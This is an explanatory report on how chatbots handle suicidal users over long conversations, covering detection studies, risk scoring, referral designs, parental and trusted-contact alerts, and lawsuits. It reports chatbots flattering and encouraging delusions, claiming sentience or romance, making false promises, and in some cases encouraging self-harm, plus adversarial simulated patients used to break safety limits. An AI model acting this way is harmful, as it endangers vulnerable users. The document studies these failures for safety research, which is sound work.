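A longer conversation is more likely to include an unsafe reply, even if the chatbot never gets worse. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 100 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A study of long conversations therefore has to separate the effect of having more replies from any increase in the chance that each reply is unsafe.

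### What OpenAI admitted and changed

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly offers a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later gives an answer that breaks the company's rules.

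A week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. In October it reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In the company's 40-turn test of suicide and self-harm conversations, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as earlier messages accumulated, while the October version was steadier, according to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 article by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues in JMIR Mental Health.

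OpenAI's safety summaries followed in May 2026. NeuronFeed reported that in the company's own tests on suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. If those are relative gains, 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, so the figures don't show how many unsafe replies remain.

### Detection declines with depth

Independent evidence comes from Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*. They took 400 statements that clinicians had checked, some expressing suicidal ideation and some not, and inserted them up to 200 turns into real psychotherapy transcripts and synthetic conversations. Then 49 LLMs and eight clinicians judged whether each statement expressed suicidal ideation. The researchers scored them with F1, which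 combines positive predictive value (PPV) and sensitivity:

F1 = 2 × (PPV × sensitivity) / (PPV + sensitivity)

Clinicians scored 0.86 on average, both at the start of a conversation and 200 turns in. A rater with a PPV of 90% and a sensitivity of 82% would get the same score. Every family of models got worse as the conversation went on. Larger and newer models did better overall but still declined.

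Despite the decline, eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians at 200 turns. But a developer who tests a model only on short prompts will overestimate how well it detects suicidal ideation later in a conversation.

The researchers then gave 12 of the best models conversations of up to 1,500 turns, and found that performance depended on the content of the conversation as well as its length. Performance dropped most in adversarial conversations. Repeating the task instructions raised F1 by a median of 0.12 in therapy conversations, recovering 89% of the loss, but by only 0.08 in adversarial ones, recovering 38%. Dividing the gains by those shares suggests typical losses of roughly 0.13 in therapy conversations and 0.21 in adversarial ones.

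A reminder restored most of the models' performance in therapy conversations, so they had apparently drifted from their task but could still understand the statements. An app could easily repeat its safety instructions at regular intervals. It is less clear whether this would help a chatbot notice a signal in the middle of other work, because these models were explicitly told to look for one.

### The same disclosures, all at once or one by one

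Kalinich and colleagues put the whole signal in one statement. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested signals spread across several messages, using the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao. They wrote eight five-message scenarios in which suicide risk rises, and four in which a user is very distressed but not suicidal. They gave each app the messages in three ways: one at a time in separate chats, in an ordinary conversation, and combined in a single prompt with an instruction to consider everything.

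| How the app received the messages | Timely, suitable advice to get help | Suitable advice by the third message | Replies that wrongly identified suicide risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate chats | 10 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 7 of 60 |
| Ordinary conversation | 12 of 24 | 1 of 24 | 11 of 60 |
| Gathered into one prompt | 21 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 13 of 60 |

The apps did barely better in an ordinary conversation, where every earlier disclosure was available to them, than when they had only the latest message. In 12 of 96 steps from one message to the next, the risk rose but their replies became less urgent.

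The gathered prompt differed in several ways, including the instruction, so it's unclear which difference helped. Results also varied widely between apps. In ordinary conversation, ChatGPT did slightly better than with the gathered prompt, while Doubao succeeded in seven fewer of its eight scenarios. Eight scenarios are too few for precise comparisons, but ChatGPT's result suggests that the weakness isn't inevitable. Developers of a model with this weakness could have a second model periodically reread the user's messages together, though this would cause some extra false alarms.

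### Promises a chatbot shouldn't make

A chatbot can also recognize distress but gradually take on a role it can't fulfill. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play 50 patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-3. In one version, the patient followed a fixed path from everyday problems to demands that tested the model's limits. In the other, the patient adjusted to each reply and pressed on points where the model had become less firm. A conversation ended as soon as the model crossed a safety limit, for example by guaranteeing that nothing would go wrong, offering to act as the person's therapist, or approving of self-harm.

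Models breached a limit in a similar share of conversations on the fixed path (87.3%) and with the adaptive patient (88%). The breach came earlier with the adaptive patient, at turn 4.64 on average, compared with turn 9.21 on the fixed path.

These figures alone don't prove that the models weakened over time. A model with a constant 10% chance of failing at each turn would also fail in about 88% of 20-turn conversations, with the first failure at about turn 7 on average. Breaches on the fixed path came later than turn 7, as gradual weakening would predict, but the patient's demands also grew by design. With the adaptive patient, breaches came earlier. Pressure therefore seems to matter more than the number of messages, which fits Kalinich and colleagues' finding about content.

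About half of the breaches involved false certainty, such as telling someone they would definitely be fine. Another 20.5% involved taking on a professional role, and 12.1% encouraged dependence. In one conversation, Gemini agreed to hold a newly sober man strictly accountable every night and keep it confidential. Approval of self-harm was rare, so the 87% figure is not a rate of dangerous replies about suicide. But a person at risk who hears that everything will be fine has less reason to seek help.

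GPT-5.2 also judged the conversations and planned the adaptive patient's next moves, and the researchers checked logs from only 20 of the patients by hand. Breaches were more common in Chinese than in English, another sign that results in English may not hold in other languages. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) likewise found harms over several turns that fixed benchmarks missed. But their software kept revising conversations to provoke a failure, so its failure rates are weak evidence of how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

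### Inside the logs of delusional spirals

Real long conversations are hard to obtain. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, which the chatbot often encouraged, and one user died by suicide while messaging. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

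The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, an average of about 20,600 messages and 250 conversations per person. The median conversation had only 14 messages. Much of each person's history was therefore spread over many chats, and a safeguard that starts afresh with each chat would miss what was said in earlier ones.

An LLM labeled the messages, and two researchers checked the 81 it flagged for suicidal or self-harm thoughts and confirmed 69. The chatbots acknowledged the person's feelings in 66.2% of these cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, or about seven cases, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. A reply could fall into more than one category.

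These percentages describe people who had already come to harm and mostly used a model that ChatGPT no longer offers, so they can't be applied to users in general. They also combine early and late messages, so they can't show whether replies got worse as conversations got longer. The researchers checked only a sample of the labels for the chatbots' replies, and they never saw any suicidal messages that the LLM missed.

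The logs are more informative about how a chatbot adapts to its user. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. The affection may have kept people talking, or people who were already attached may have talked longer and expressed more affection. In either case, someone who believes that a chatbot loves them may trust it more than they trust a relative when they are thinking of suicide.

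### Judging the whole conversation

Morrin and colleagues argue that safety tests should assess how a conversation develops instead of grading its last reply. They compare the current approach to an alcohol program that helps only people who are visibly jaundiced. Many newer tests are five turns long, but harmful spirals can continue for hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

The proposed test would record when a warning sign first appeared, how the chatbot responded, and whether it kept offering support in later turns. Researchers would check whether short tests predict how the chatbot behaves in long, realistic conversations. They would also ask users after a chat how agitated they felt and how strongly they wanted to continue, and later how they slept. Two people can write similar words in very different states of mind, and the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least.

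*The interactive turn in generative AI for self-harm* (2026) considers how conversations about self-injury change across messages. If someone describes self-harm as the only way to stop their thoughts and then tentatively considers alternatives, the conversation is improving, although a filter might flag several of its messages. Small talk that drifts into more and more detail about methods is getting worse, even if no single message would be flagged.

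Morrin and colleagues' article makes an argument and contains no new data. They accept that checks on single replies remain essential for immediate dangers. In practice, changes over a conversation can be hard to interpret. A user who moves from hints to a plain statement of suicidal thoughts may be in greater danger, or may have come to trust the chatbot enough to tell it. Asking the person directly, as Morrin and colleagues suggest, is probably the only way to tell which.

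### Scoring change from turn to turn

To act on a trajectory during a live conversation, an app needs a score that carries over from one message to the next. A simple version is a running total that fades:

Rₜ = d × Rₜ₋₁ + sₜ

Here sₜ is the risk score of the latest message, Rₜ₋₁ is the previous total, and d is the share of that total that the app keeps. Suppose four messages score 1, 1, 2 and 2, and the app flags any total of 3 or more. No message would trigger a flag alone. If d is 0.8, the totals are 1.0, 1.8, 3.4 and 4.8, so the app first raises a flag at the third message. If d is 0.2, the totals are 1.0, 1.2, 2.2 and 2.4, so the app never raises a flag.

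A long memory can raise a user's score even when their mood hasn't changed. If the app carries 80% of the running total into each new message (d = 0.8), a user who is steadily unhappy and scores 1 every time reaches 3.4 at the fifth message. The app could compare users with their own usual level instead, but then it might treat constant suicidal thoughts as normal for that person.

A December 2025 proposal measures the chatbot's side of the conversation. GAUGE, which Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, is meant to detect replies that deepen distress without containing anything openly harmful. An LLM writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. GAUGE reads the probabilities of a fixed list of emotion words at each step, whether or not the model uses those words, and averages them over the reply to get a list of numbers, z.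 The researchers had already computed a reference list, λ, from dialogues that people had labeled safe or harmful, by moving it toward the harmful ones and away from the safe ones. One of GAUGE's two scores is the cosine similarity between the lists:

score = cos(λ, z)

A high score means the reply leans the same way emotionally as the harmful examples. Because the model computes these probabilities anyway, GAUGE adds only 2% to 3% to the running time.

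Park and colleagues tested GAUGE with Llama 3.1 8B on DiaSafety, a public collection of dialogues in which the harm depends mostly on context. GAUGE ranked a harmful dialogue above a safe one 67% of the time, compared with 59% for Meta's Llama Guard classifier and 50% by chance. In a second test, 18 of 299 requests unsuitable for children got past GAUGE, and 291 got past Llama Guard. This test included only harmful requests, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored perfectly.

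A ranking accuracy of 67% is too low to justify interrupting someone. The researchers warn that GAUGE may flag genuine empathy, such as "I understand why you feel hopeless", and miss slang and emojis. GAUGE also scores the course of a single reply, so a developer would have to track scores across many replies to detect drift over weeks. This test doesn't show whether that works.

### Remembering risk, and what it costs

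*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes how Sona, a purpose-built chatbot, carries risk information between conversations. When a conversation ends, an LLM classifier reads the full transcript, along with earlier alert records, stored memories about the user and up to five summaries of past conversations. This history can help the classifier interpret an ambiguous remark, but it can't trigger an alert unless the current conversation also contains evidence of risk.

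That rule keeps an old crisis from triggering alerts indefinitely. It also stops the system from acting on a pattern that appears only across conversations if the latest one contains nothing worrying. In an outside benchmark, the classifier flagged all 58 conversations with active suicidal ideation and only 2 of 309 harmless ones. But Glasner and colleagues didn't compare it with a version that had no memory, so nobody knows how much the history helped.

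Memory also turns a passing disclosure into a record. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts late at night may not expect the chatbot to read next week's messages in light of them. Other people could see the record through a shared account, a data breach or a legal demand. If a summary records a joke as a crisis, the chatbot can keep treating the user as fragile in later replies. Some of the young adults in Jeon and colleagues' workshop would start a new chat when a chatbot pushed back, but that doesn't give them a fresh start if the chatbot remembers the old one.

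If people respond by disclosing less, the system loses the signals it was built to remember. An app can reduce this risk by storing a short note instead of the transcript, deleting it after a set time, limiting who can read it, and letting the user see and correct it. For research that links transcripts to health records, Morrin and colleagues recommend similar limits, along with informed consent and keeping names separate from the data. However, deleting the note can remove useful information, because a past attempt remains a strong warning sign long after the note would have expired.

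### Check-ins and breaks

Regular check-ins need less stored history because the app asks again. On the first questionnaire in the second phase of the Sona study, 133 of 650 participants reported thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Over the next 30 days, conversations and a repeat questionnaire raised alerts for another 39 people, bringing the total to 172. One participant whom staff couldn't reach after the first questionnaire triggered another alert at 30 days, then disclosed current suicidal thoughts and a concrete plan.

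A month is a long gap between questions when suicidal impulses can shift within minutes. Daily questions might catch more of these shifts, but people would probably tire of them and start tapping "no". A sensible compromise is to ask at long intervals by default and sooner after a worrying conversation. No trial has compared question schedules for chatbots.

Chatbots can limit long conversations by capping their length or suggesting breaks. Microsoft temporarily capped the length of Bing chats in 2023, after finding that long sessions were more likely to stray from the intended tone. ChatGPT began suggesting breaks during long sessions in August 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT*. A break may help someone sleep or call a friend, and starting a new chat gives the model its instructions again. But if the model has no memory of earlier chats,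 it also loses every warning sign that appeared in them.

The timing of a break also matters. Morrin and colleagues point out that patients tend to do worse when a therapist ends treatment early, and that a dropped call to a crisis line can interrupt efforts to calm the caller. Neither finding is about chatbots, but both are reasons not to enforce a break in the middle of a crisis. An app that already tracks risk could delay the break reminder until the user says they are safe or reaches someone who can help.

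## Who should be told when risk is detected, and who decides?

A chatbot that detects risk can either leave the user to contact someone (self-referral) or contact someone itself (auto-referral). Developers have at least seven options, listed here from least to most intrusive.

| Option | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a crisis line | The user's country and a number that works there | The user ignores it or feels dismissed |
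| Helping the user make contact | Some idea of what is stopping them | The chatbot steers them toward an unsafe person, or takes too long |
| Writing a safety plan | Time and the user's cooperation | The plan is generic, or the user can't find it in a crisis |
| Live transfer to a person | The user's agreement and trained staff at all hours | Nobody is free, or the user leaves while waiting |
| Review by a clinician | Staff, consent to read the conversation, and a way to reach the user | The review comes too late, or false alarms swamp the staff |
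| Alerting a chosen contact or parent | The identity of both people and, normally, their consent | The contact misses the message, reacts badly or is the source of the danger |
| Calling emergency services | The user's identity and location, and staff to confirm the danger | The response harms the user, or other users stop disclosing |

An anonymous app can offer the first four, because a crisis counselor can talk to someone without knowing their name. The other three achieve little unless the company can identify the user. But many people confide in chatbots because they think nobody will find out, so collecting names and phone numbers for safety could lead fewer people to disclose a risk.

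### Do people call the number?

There is little evidence on whether people use the crisis lines that chatbots show them, and much of it is discouraging. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 53 Americans about using AI in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterward, even when the chatbot had kept recommending one. One person, frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep.

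Some users may still call a crisis line, even though none of the 53 participants reported doing so. Only four described being actively suicidal when they turned to AI, and the researchers didn't collect transcripts, so it is unclear how many people saw a crisis line number. Even if all of them did, zero callers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.5%. The survey also asked about one memorable experience with AI, and someone who had quickly moved on to a crisis line might have chosen a different experience.

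The Koko trial points the other way. About 40% of the control-group participants who answered the follow-up said they had used a crisis service after seeing only a list. But their posts had suggested a crisis, so they may have had more reason to call than most people in the survey.

Knowing about a helpline doesn't ensure that people use it. According to Van der Burgt, about 3,800 people a month take an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on the Dutch helpline's own website. About 70% score high, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

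Search engines have shown crisis numbers for more than a decade, but according to *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Suicide.ca, Quebec’s Digital Suicide Prevention Strategy Platform*, there were no known published data on whether Google's numbers lead more people to call. Zuromski and colleagues report the same gap for young people who use chatbots. The companies know how many users tap on a number, but outside researchers can't see those figures. Researchers would also need data from crisis lines, since a tap doesn't show that anyone stayed on the line.

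Many people don't follow referrals from human counselors either. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review of 24 studies, includes one based on interviews with 376 people who had called the US national lifeline. Only 44% of the suicidal or crisis callers referred for mental health care went on to use it. Money, practical obstacles and attitudes toward care stopped many of the others. It would be unfair to expect nearly everyone to follow a chatbot's referral when fewer than half of these callers followed a trained counselor's.

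### Making the next step smaller

Ajmani and colleagues argue that people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis often want help but aren't ready to call anyone, so the chatbot should prepare them to reach out, which they call "bridging". The mental health experts they interviewed suggested asking whether the user has a person or place to go to tomorrow, or listing people who might be supportive. The chatbot could also help the user practice what to say.

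Many survey respondents did take a useful step after talking to AI. Of those surveyed, 22% used a coping exercise the chatbot suggested, 20% sought professional care and 18% talked to a friend or relative. One person described the chatbot as a "life-saving bridge" that got them through the night until they could call their regular therapist. But the survey had no comparison group, so some of these people might have sought help anyway, and those who only did a coping exercise hadn't reached another person. Half of the ten researchers worked for Microsoft, which has its own chatbot.

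Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) automated a small part of this preparation in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*. Their program uses fixed if-then rules to address the obstacles that keep people from using services such as 988. The rules prevent it from improvising a dangerous reply, but they also limit it to answering objections the developers anticipated.

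A safety plan also prepares the person for later crises and includes ways to keep away from anything they might use to hurt themselves. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan. A chatbot can take a user through the plan's headings at any hour, but the user has to supply the answers. If the chatbot fills them in, the plan becomes general advice. The user also needs a copy outside the chat, because they may not want to open the app in the next crisis.

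The next option is a "warm handoff", in which a provider connects the person directly to the next helper. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. That research concerned human providers, and a teenager with anxiety may not be in a crisis. Still, with a warm handoff, people don't have to contact the next helper on their own, which many fail to do.

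Zuromski and colleagues report that some chatbots now let users contact a crisis line from inside the chat. In a full handoff, the chatbot would help set up a live connection to a counselor. Developers would have to decide who starts the transfer, what happens if no counselor is free, and who is responsible for the user during the transfer. Zuromski and colleagues work for Crisis Text Line, which could receive such transfers, but they treat whether transfers help users as an open question. Any benefit is limited by how well the crisis service itself works. They report that text-based crisis services reduce short-term distress, but that there isn't enough evidence to show they reduce suicidal thoughts or behavior in young people.

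### A protocol from before ChatGPT

In *Considering patient safety in autonomous e-mental health systems*, Tielman, Neerincx and colleagues (2019) set out when and how software should refer someone, using three flow charts for detection, auto-referral and self-referral. To develop the charts, they interviewed eight experts in clinical psychology, human-computer interaction or technology-based therapy, discussed the results at a workshop, and combined them with existing safety protocols.

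The program first looks for possible risk by screening the user's messages for key phrases or asking set questions. It then checks whether the risk is serious enough to involve a person. If a suitable questionnaire exists, clinicians help choose the score that triggers a referral, and the developer adjusts it if the program flags too many or too few people. Otherwise, the program checks how long the problem has lasted, how severe it is and whether it is getting worse. By default, it refers the user if at least two of these three factors are concerning.

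The default referral rule works better for insomnia than for suicide. Someone who has slept badly for months and is getting worse qualifies even if the problem is still mild, but someone who decided an hour ago to end their life might not, because the danger is severe but new, and may not be increasing. Severity alone therefore has to be enough for referral when the risk is suicide. Tielman and colleagues say that suicide should lead to referral sooner than sleep problems do, and that developers can change the number of factors required.

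They also advise against giving people a suicide questionnaire unless there is already a sign of risk, because hearing about suicide might prompt vulnerable people to act. But the source they cite is about suicide and the media, and NHS England's guidance says the opposite about direct questions, so this is a weak reason to withhold them.

For auto-referral, the user must have agreed in advance. If a human caregiver can take over immediately, the program tells the user and hands over the conversation. If not, the next step depends on how urgent the situation is:

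- **In a crisis**, the program alerts the caregiver, tells the user it has done so, and says when to expect contact. It also explains how to reach the caregiver directly, in case the connection fails, and suggests ways to reduce the danger in the meantime.
- **Outside a crisis**, the program asks the user to make contact and sends the caregiver a message as a backup. The caregiver gets in touch only if the user hasn't done so within a set time.

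The second arrangement is a good compromise because it lets the user act first but doesn't depend on them doing so. But it assumes that the user already has a caregiver, which is often true in a clinic's app but rarely on ChatGPT. Tielman and colleagues didn't test the detection or auto-referral protocols, and they leave open whether some risks are so severe that safety should take priority over consent.

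### Facilitate, persuade or accept

An anonymous program can't alert anyone, so it has to get users to refer themselves. Under the third protocol, the program chooses among three strategies. To "facilitate", it gives contact details. To "persuade", it first tries to increase the user's motivation, then says it will provide the details unless the user objects. To "accept", it acknowledges that the user doesn't want human care but still leaves the details in case they change their mind.

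| | User is unwilling | User is unsure | User is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe problem | Persuade | Persuade | Facilitate |
| Moderate problem | Accept | Persuade | Facilitate |
| Mild problem | Accept | Accept | Facilitate |

In theory, people reject suggestions that are too far from what they already find acceptable, and pushing them may harden their resistance. Tielman and colleagues think persuasion is still worth trying when the problem is severe, because there is little to lose.

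They tested this with 160 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid online tasks. Participants imagined having sleep problems, not a suicidal crisis. Each read three scenarios that varied in how severe the insomnia was and how willing the person was to see a therapist, and chatted with an animated agent after each one. The agent used one of the three strategies, assigned at random.

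To make the reluctance realistic, the researchers asked beforehand what would most likely keep each participant from getting help. About 80% said money, and the rest chose travel time or stigma. Each participant's scenario then used the obstacle they had named. For example, someone who had said $50 an hour would definitely be a problem might read that the only clinic charged at least that much.

After each chat, participants rated how likely they would be to seek human care and to talk to the agent again, and how well the agent had listened. In the three situations where the protocol recommends persuasion, persuasion raised people's intention to seek care more than either alternative. People who were already willing to see someone intended to do so after getting just the contact details, and persuasion did not increase that intention.

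Acceptance did worse than expected. In the three situations where the protocol recommends it, participants felt the agent had listened better when it tried to persuade them. The strategies made no clear difference to whether participants would return. Tielman and colleagues suggest that their scenarios may not have created real resistance, because the agent could partly solve problems of cost and travel.

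They conclude that the program should tailor its strategy to the user, but the results support this only weakly. If tailoring mattered much, the best strategy should have changed with the situation, but the overall analysis showed no interaction between strategy and situation for any of the three ratings. Some narrower comparisons did show one, but only for how well people felt the agent had listened. A simpler reading is that one attempt at persuasion is a reasonable default and does no obvious harm to people who are already willing.

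This is useful evidence about how to word a referral, but weak evidence about suicide. A person imagining insomnia can calmly weigh the price of a therapist, but a suicidal person may fear the police or believe that nobody can help, and an agent can't remove those obstacles as easily. The researchers also measured intentions to see a therapist about an imaginary problem, which may not predict whether people with a real one would make an appointment.

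### Clinicians who read the alerts

In a purpose-built app, clinicians can check each alert before anyone contacts the user. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-week pilot that took this approach, in which 125 adults with at least mild anxiety or depression used an iPhone app from Spring Health. A classifier monitored their conversations for signs of harm to themselves, to others or from others. The team set it to be highly sensitive because the app was at an early stage.

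Ten participants (8.0%) each triggered one alert. A clinician reviewed each alert within two hours and decided that none needed a phone call. Only five alerts concerned possible self-harm. In those conversations, people mentioned death in another context, such as a panic attack, or described a risk factor, such as feeling like a burden, but none expressed suicidal thoughts.

The result is almost no evidence of how the arrangement would work in a crisis. The researchers, who were employees of the company, excluded people who reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, people with serious mental illness, and people already in therapy. These exclusions were sensible for an unproven app, but they meant the clinicians never faced the kind of case they were there to handle.

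The pilot is more useful as a guide to staffing. If 8% of users triggered an alert every two weeks, an app with 100,000 active users would produce about 570 alerts a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 95 hours, or the full shifts of 12 clinicians. Ordinary users might trigger fewer alerts because, unlike the pilot's participants, they wouldn't be paid to use the app for an hour a week. But some would have suicidal thoughts, which could raise the number. A company can reduce the workload by making the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more people.

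A two-hour wait is also long in a crisis, so the app has to offer some help immediately. A clinician who calls may get no answer, as happened in the Sona study.

*Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment, designed with help from ten people who had recovered from an eating disorder and seven psychologists. When the prototype detects serious medical or psychiatric risk, it can end the session, tell the user to go to a hospital emergency department, and alert their doctor. It can alert a doctor because people on a treatment waitlist already have one.

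Both groups approved of the design, but those who had recovered wanted the chatbot to explain at the start that it might alert someone. That seems essential, because a person who learns about the alert only after confiding has had no chance to decide whether to confide. Ending the session is harder to defend, because it cuts off the only conversation the user was having, and the doctor may not see the alert for hours. Tielman and colleagues' protocol handles this better by telling the user when to expect contact and offering ways to stay safe until then.

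### A contact chosen in advance

ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant with no clinician for each user, so OpenAI lets users nominate a friend. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes this optional feature for adults. The user adds one adult in the settings, and the feature starts working only if that person accepts within a week.

If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the situation. If they think the concern may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text or in the app. OpenAI aims to complete these reviews in under an hour.

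A trusted contact doesn't see the chat. In the sample message on OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the contact learns only that the user discussed suicide "in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern". OpenAI asks the contact to reach out to the user, adds that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe, and suggests calling emergency services if the contact fears immediate danger. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service.

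Human reviewers do read the conversation, though. The help page says that users always get a warning first. Warning them is honest and gives them a last chance to tell the contact personally, but it could also make a frightened user stop talking.

It is less clear what kind of disclosure triggers an alert, because the May announcement refers to self-harm while the help page refers only to suicide. A user who self-harms without wanting to die can't easily tell whether the feature covers them, and may have strong feelings about whether a friend should know.

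The Trusted Contact safeguard is also led by the user, who opts in, chooses the contact and can remove them at any time. This respects the user's judgment when it is likely to be good, and it resembles the crisis planning that Pendse and colleagues recommend. But it protects only people who expect a crisis and have someone to name. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman told NPR that people who think they are a burden may be the least willing to sign up.

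Users also have to know that the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee asked her editor and several other users, and none had received a notice about it. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it during setup either. When Chatterjee asked ChatGPT about the feature, it suggested that she might be thinking of another app, and didn't confirm that the feature existed until she corrected it.

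The test was small, and the colleague seems to have been using voice mode, where OpenAI says the feature isn't yet available. That may explain the chatbot's confused responses, but not why longtime users hadn't heard of the feature. OpenAI told NPR that adoption had been "good" but didn't give a number. It also said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature to someone who is typing about suicidal thoughts. A suggestion at that point comes late, because the contact still has to accept the invitation.

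The suicide prevention researcher Holly Wilcox told NPR that offering the feature to all users before any emergency would be ideal. This would be an easy change, since the app already asks new users to make other choices. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside ran focus groups with people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt, and they wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

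A well-chosen friend can help in ways a crisis line can't, such as by coming over. But a friend who receives the alert has to decide whether to call the police without having seen the conversation. OpenAI recommends discussing the role with the friend beforehand, and users would be wise to talk about that decision too.

### When the contact is a parent

Teenagers have less choice. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes alerts for parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. The teenager has to accept the link, but can't later remove it without the parent finding out. If the software detects possible self-harm and trained reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text and phone notification, unless they have opted out. OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes raise a false alarm, but says alerting a parent is better than staying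 silent.

Telling a parent that a teenager may be at risk is probably right for most families. A parent can stay with the teenager through the night and remove dangers from the home, and usually has legal responsibility for getting them care. A 13-year-old is also less able than an adult to judge whether they need help.

But sometimes the parent is part of the danger. One adult in Ajmani and colleagues' survey was distressed about being LGBTQ+ while living among people they described as homophobic, and had not come out to family or friends. A teenager in that position could face questions at home that they can't safely answer. OpenAI says it shares only the information needed to protect the teenager, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

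Zuromski and colleagues say that research hasn't adequately addressed how to recognize when involving a parent would be unsafe. The reviewers could look for signs of abuse or fear of a parent before sending an alert. A better design might let families name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor, to contact when the reviewers have doubts. The teenager should help choose that person, for the same reason that adults choose their own contact.

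### Sending help that nobody asked for

Crisis lines sometimes call the police when they judge that someone is about to die. Crisis workers call this "active rescue", and it can lead to an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. The argument for it is that if a person is about to act on an impulse that might pass, an unwanted visit can save their life, and they can object to it later.

Saltz and Leibowicz consulted people, including some with experience of suicide and self-harm, who described active rescue as often fraught. Police may use force, especially against minority groups that already face more police violence. Fear of a forced hospital stay keeps some people silent, and a bad stay can make people less likely to seek help again. Hospitalization can also harm someone whose crisis has already passed. These accounts come from consultations, so they don't show how often rescue causes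 harm or how that compares with the lives it saves.

AI companies have mostly avoided contacting the police or emergency services about users at risk of self-harm. In August 2025, in a policy quoted by Saltz and Leibowicz, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The next month, when it announced parental controls, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it couldn't reach a parent. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police or directly to human support. Therapists, by contrast, have legal duties that specify when they must act.

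A chatbot company is in a worse position than a crisis counselor to order a rescue. The counselor is talking to the person and can try to agree on a safer plan first. A company reviewer has a transcript, which may contain a joke or fiction, and often has no reliable address. When real emergencies are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms, and each one could send armed officers to the home of someone who is safe.

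The strongest objection to a rescue policy is its effect on other users. Fear of the police was already among the most common reasons people in the Koko trial gave for avoiding crisis services. If users expected a chatbot to involve the police, many might say less, including those whom a calm conversation or a call to a friend could have helped. The policy could then lead to deaths even if every rescue succeeded. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, which matters more than any improvement in the classifier.

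For now, a company should call emergency services only when a user says they are harming themselves or are about to, won't contact anyone, and can't be reached through a person they have chosen. A trained person should make the decision, preferably while the chatbot or a counselor keeps talking to the user. The app should explain this rule in plain words before the user confides anything.

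## What do the deaths now in court and the new laws show?

Until late 2025, no US state had a law in force requiring chatbot companies to respond to suicidal users. Families who believed a chatbot had contributed to a death had to sue under general rules on defective products and negligence.

Three deaths show how noticing, asking, responding and escalating can each fail. Two of the deaths led to lawsuits. Most of what the public knows about those two comes from the complaints, in which the families' lawyers choose the evidence.

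### Sewell Setzer and a character who stayed in the story

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with characters on the companion app Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Nobody disputes that he used the app heavily, but the companies denied being to blame for his death.

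According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell told a chatbot character based on a television series that he was thinking of suicide, and it asked whether he had a plan. When he expressed doubts, it told him they were no reason not to go through with it, though at another point it told him not to talk that way. In their last exchange, he wrote about coming home to the character, and it urged him to.

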